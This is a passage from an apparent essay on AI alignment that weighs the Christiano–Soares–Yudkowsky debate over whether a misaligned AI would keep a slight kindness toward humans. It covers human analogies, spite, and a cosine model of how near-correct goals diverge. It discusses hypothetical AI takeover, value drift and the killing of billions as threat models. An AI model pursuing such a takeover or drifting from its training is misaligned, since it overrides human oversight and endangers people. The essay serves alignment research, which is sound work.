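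Christiano thinks the relevant kind of concern is simpler. In an exchange with Soares, he used "kindness" to mean the willingness to spend some resources helping existing weak beings get what they want. Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy* similarly describes niceness as giving others' preferences some weight in their own right. If aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them. An AI with such a concern would not need a separate weight for each part of a good life, because the people it was helping would supply the details. The human coordinate would be something like "these beings get what they want".

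Yudkowsky and Soares accept that pointing an AI at human preferences indirectly should be easier than listing them all. They still think it is far beyond current training methods, because the AI would need the right idea of who counts as human and what humans are trying to achieve.

### The dispute over slight kindness

Christiano's main evidence that slight kindness is plausible comes from humans. He estimates that people would collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources protecting the preferences of weaker beings. He understands Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is roughly $100 a year. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us*, he points out that people would spend more than that on treating fictional characters well or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

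He gives several reasons why AIs might be similar. The messier and more varied an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that one of them is kind. Training would hardly select against a preference that uses a trillionth of an AI's resources. Developers also train AIs to imitate people, who are often kind, and to behave kindly towards users. He concedes that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers kept training it on cases where kindness was a serious disadvantage.

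Christiano considers the objection that humans chose to ask about kindness because it is a trait they happen to have. Predicting that AIs would love ice cream because humans do would be a mistake of this kind. He replies that any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether it will be kind, so humans did not choose the question because of their own peculiarities. The reply is fair, but generalising from one species still leaves a great deal of uncertainty.

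In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that human kindness depends on many details of how people evolved and live together. Those details would differ for a very different mind, and humans probably wouldn't recognise the result as niceness. Yudkowsky has made a similar case by listing about ten contingent causes of human kindness, including the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano argued that the list supports the opposite conclusion. If ten unrelated causes each made humans a little kinder, other minds would probably have their own mix of such causes, and adding up many small causes tends to make minds more alike in kindness.

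Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. Soares might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into beings who understood friendship. Even a concern that takes very little to satisfy can lose out to a slightly different one that the agent likes better. Christiano answered that ordinary people who found their help unwelcome would try something else, and that avoiding murder doesn't require a perfect theory of what others want. Soares was less worried about help that people would reject at once than about a series of changes that people accepted one by one but that led somewhere they would never have chosen.

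Soares and Christiano disagreed less by the end of the exchange than at the start. Soares said it had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a random unfriendly AI might keep existing humans and warp them, and he put the chance of this at one in a thousand or more. Christiano considered an AI takeover dangerous even if the AI was slightly kind, and put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

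Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about survival. "Don't kill beings who want to live" is a simple rule, and AIs encounter it constantly in human writing. Soares's doubts are stronger about living well, which depends on many more details. But most of Christiano's reasons concern how developers train AIs, so they would not apply to an AI whose drift had erased the effects of its training.

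### Why would the small concern be positive?

Another participant in the exchange asked why an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on kindness would not also spend a trillionth on enjoying its enemies' suffering or on exercising arbitrary power over others. People have those tastes too, and the participant thought the combined result might be worse than being killed.

Christiano agreed that an AI might have preferences about humans that conflicted with the humans' own. But he expected training to produce much less spite than evolution did, because he could not see what an AI would gain from being spiteful during training. The participant suggested that spite could arise if developers trained AIs to compete with each other, or if they tried to teach AIs a sense of justice and produced a taste for punishment.

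If Christiano is right, an AI's small concern is more likely to be for humans than against them, so its goal is not equally likely to point in every direction. The geometric argument assumes isotropic drift, in which every direction is equally likely, and so concern for humans is as likely as concern against them. Anyone who relies on that argument therefore cannot also rely on a small concern being kind.

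A larger negative concern can also outweigh a positive one. Another commenter pointed out that people spend some money on protecting animals but far more on farming them for meat, milk and eggs. The farmed animals would probably be better off if humans had no interest in them.

### When small differences matter

If small weights can matter so much, small errors in a nearly correct goal might too. Suppose human values are spread equally over a hundred aims, each with a weight of 0.1. An AI shares all of these but also likes paperclips, with a weight of 0.11 before rescaling. The cosine between its goal and human values is 0.994. With linear utility, it turns everything into paperclips because they have the largest weight. With square-root returns, it spends 1.2% of its resources on paperclips and 98.8% on what humans want.

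If humans also have square-root returns, the human score equals the cosine. The AI pushes each feature by an amount whose square root is the size of its own weight, so the human score is the sum of the products hᵢaᵢ, which is the cosine. The best possible score is 1, so an AI with a cosine of 0.99 achieves 99% of the best outcome for humans, and one with a cosine of 0.01 achieves 1%. In this case the cosine measures exactly what Premise 1 requires. But the result holds only if each aim contributes to the score separately, so it fails if losing one aim ruins the others.

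Yudkowsky thinks human values are like that. He claims that removing a single element, such as boredom, could make the future worthless, because an AI might then replay one perfect experience forever. Carlsmith, discussing this claim, points out that some people, including friends of his, would be content with a future of repeated bliss. By Yudkowsky's standard, their values would be almost as disastrous as a paperclip maximiser's, even though they are humans with very similar minds.

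Carlsmith compares the way similar values can diverge under extreme optimisation to train lines in the San Francisco area, an analogy he takes from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several lines share the same track for many stops, then split and end in opposite places.

Carlsmith thinks many people would produce a far better future than a paperclip maximiser would, and doesn't conclude that people are all as dangerous to each other as a maximiser would be. The future might be better because people's selfish wants saturate, which leaves resources for wider concerns. Carlsmith asks whether developers could make an AI's values saturate too.
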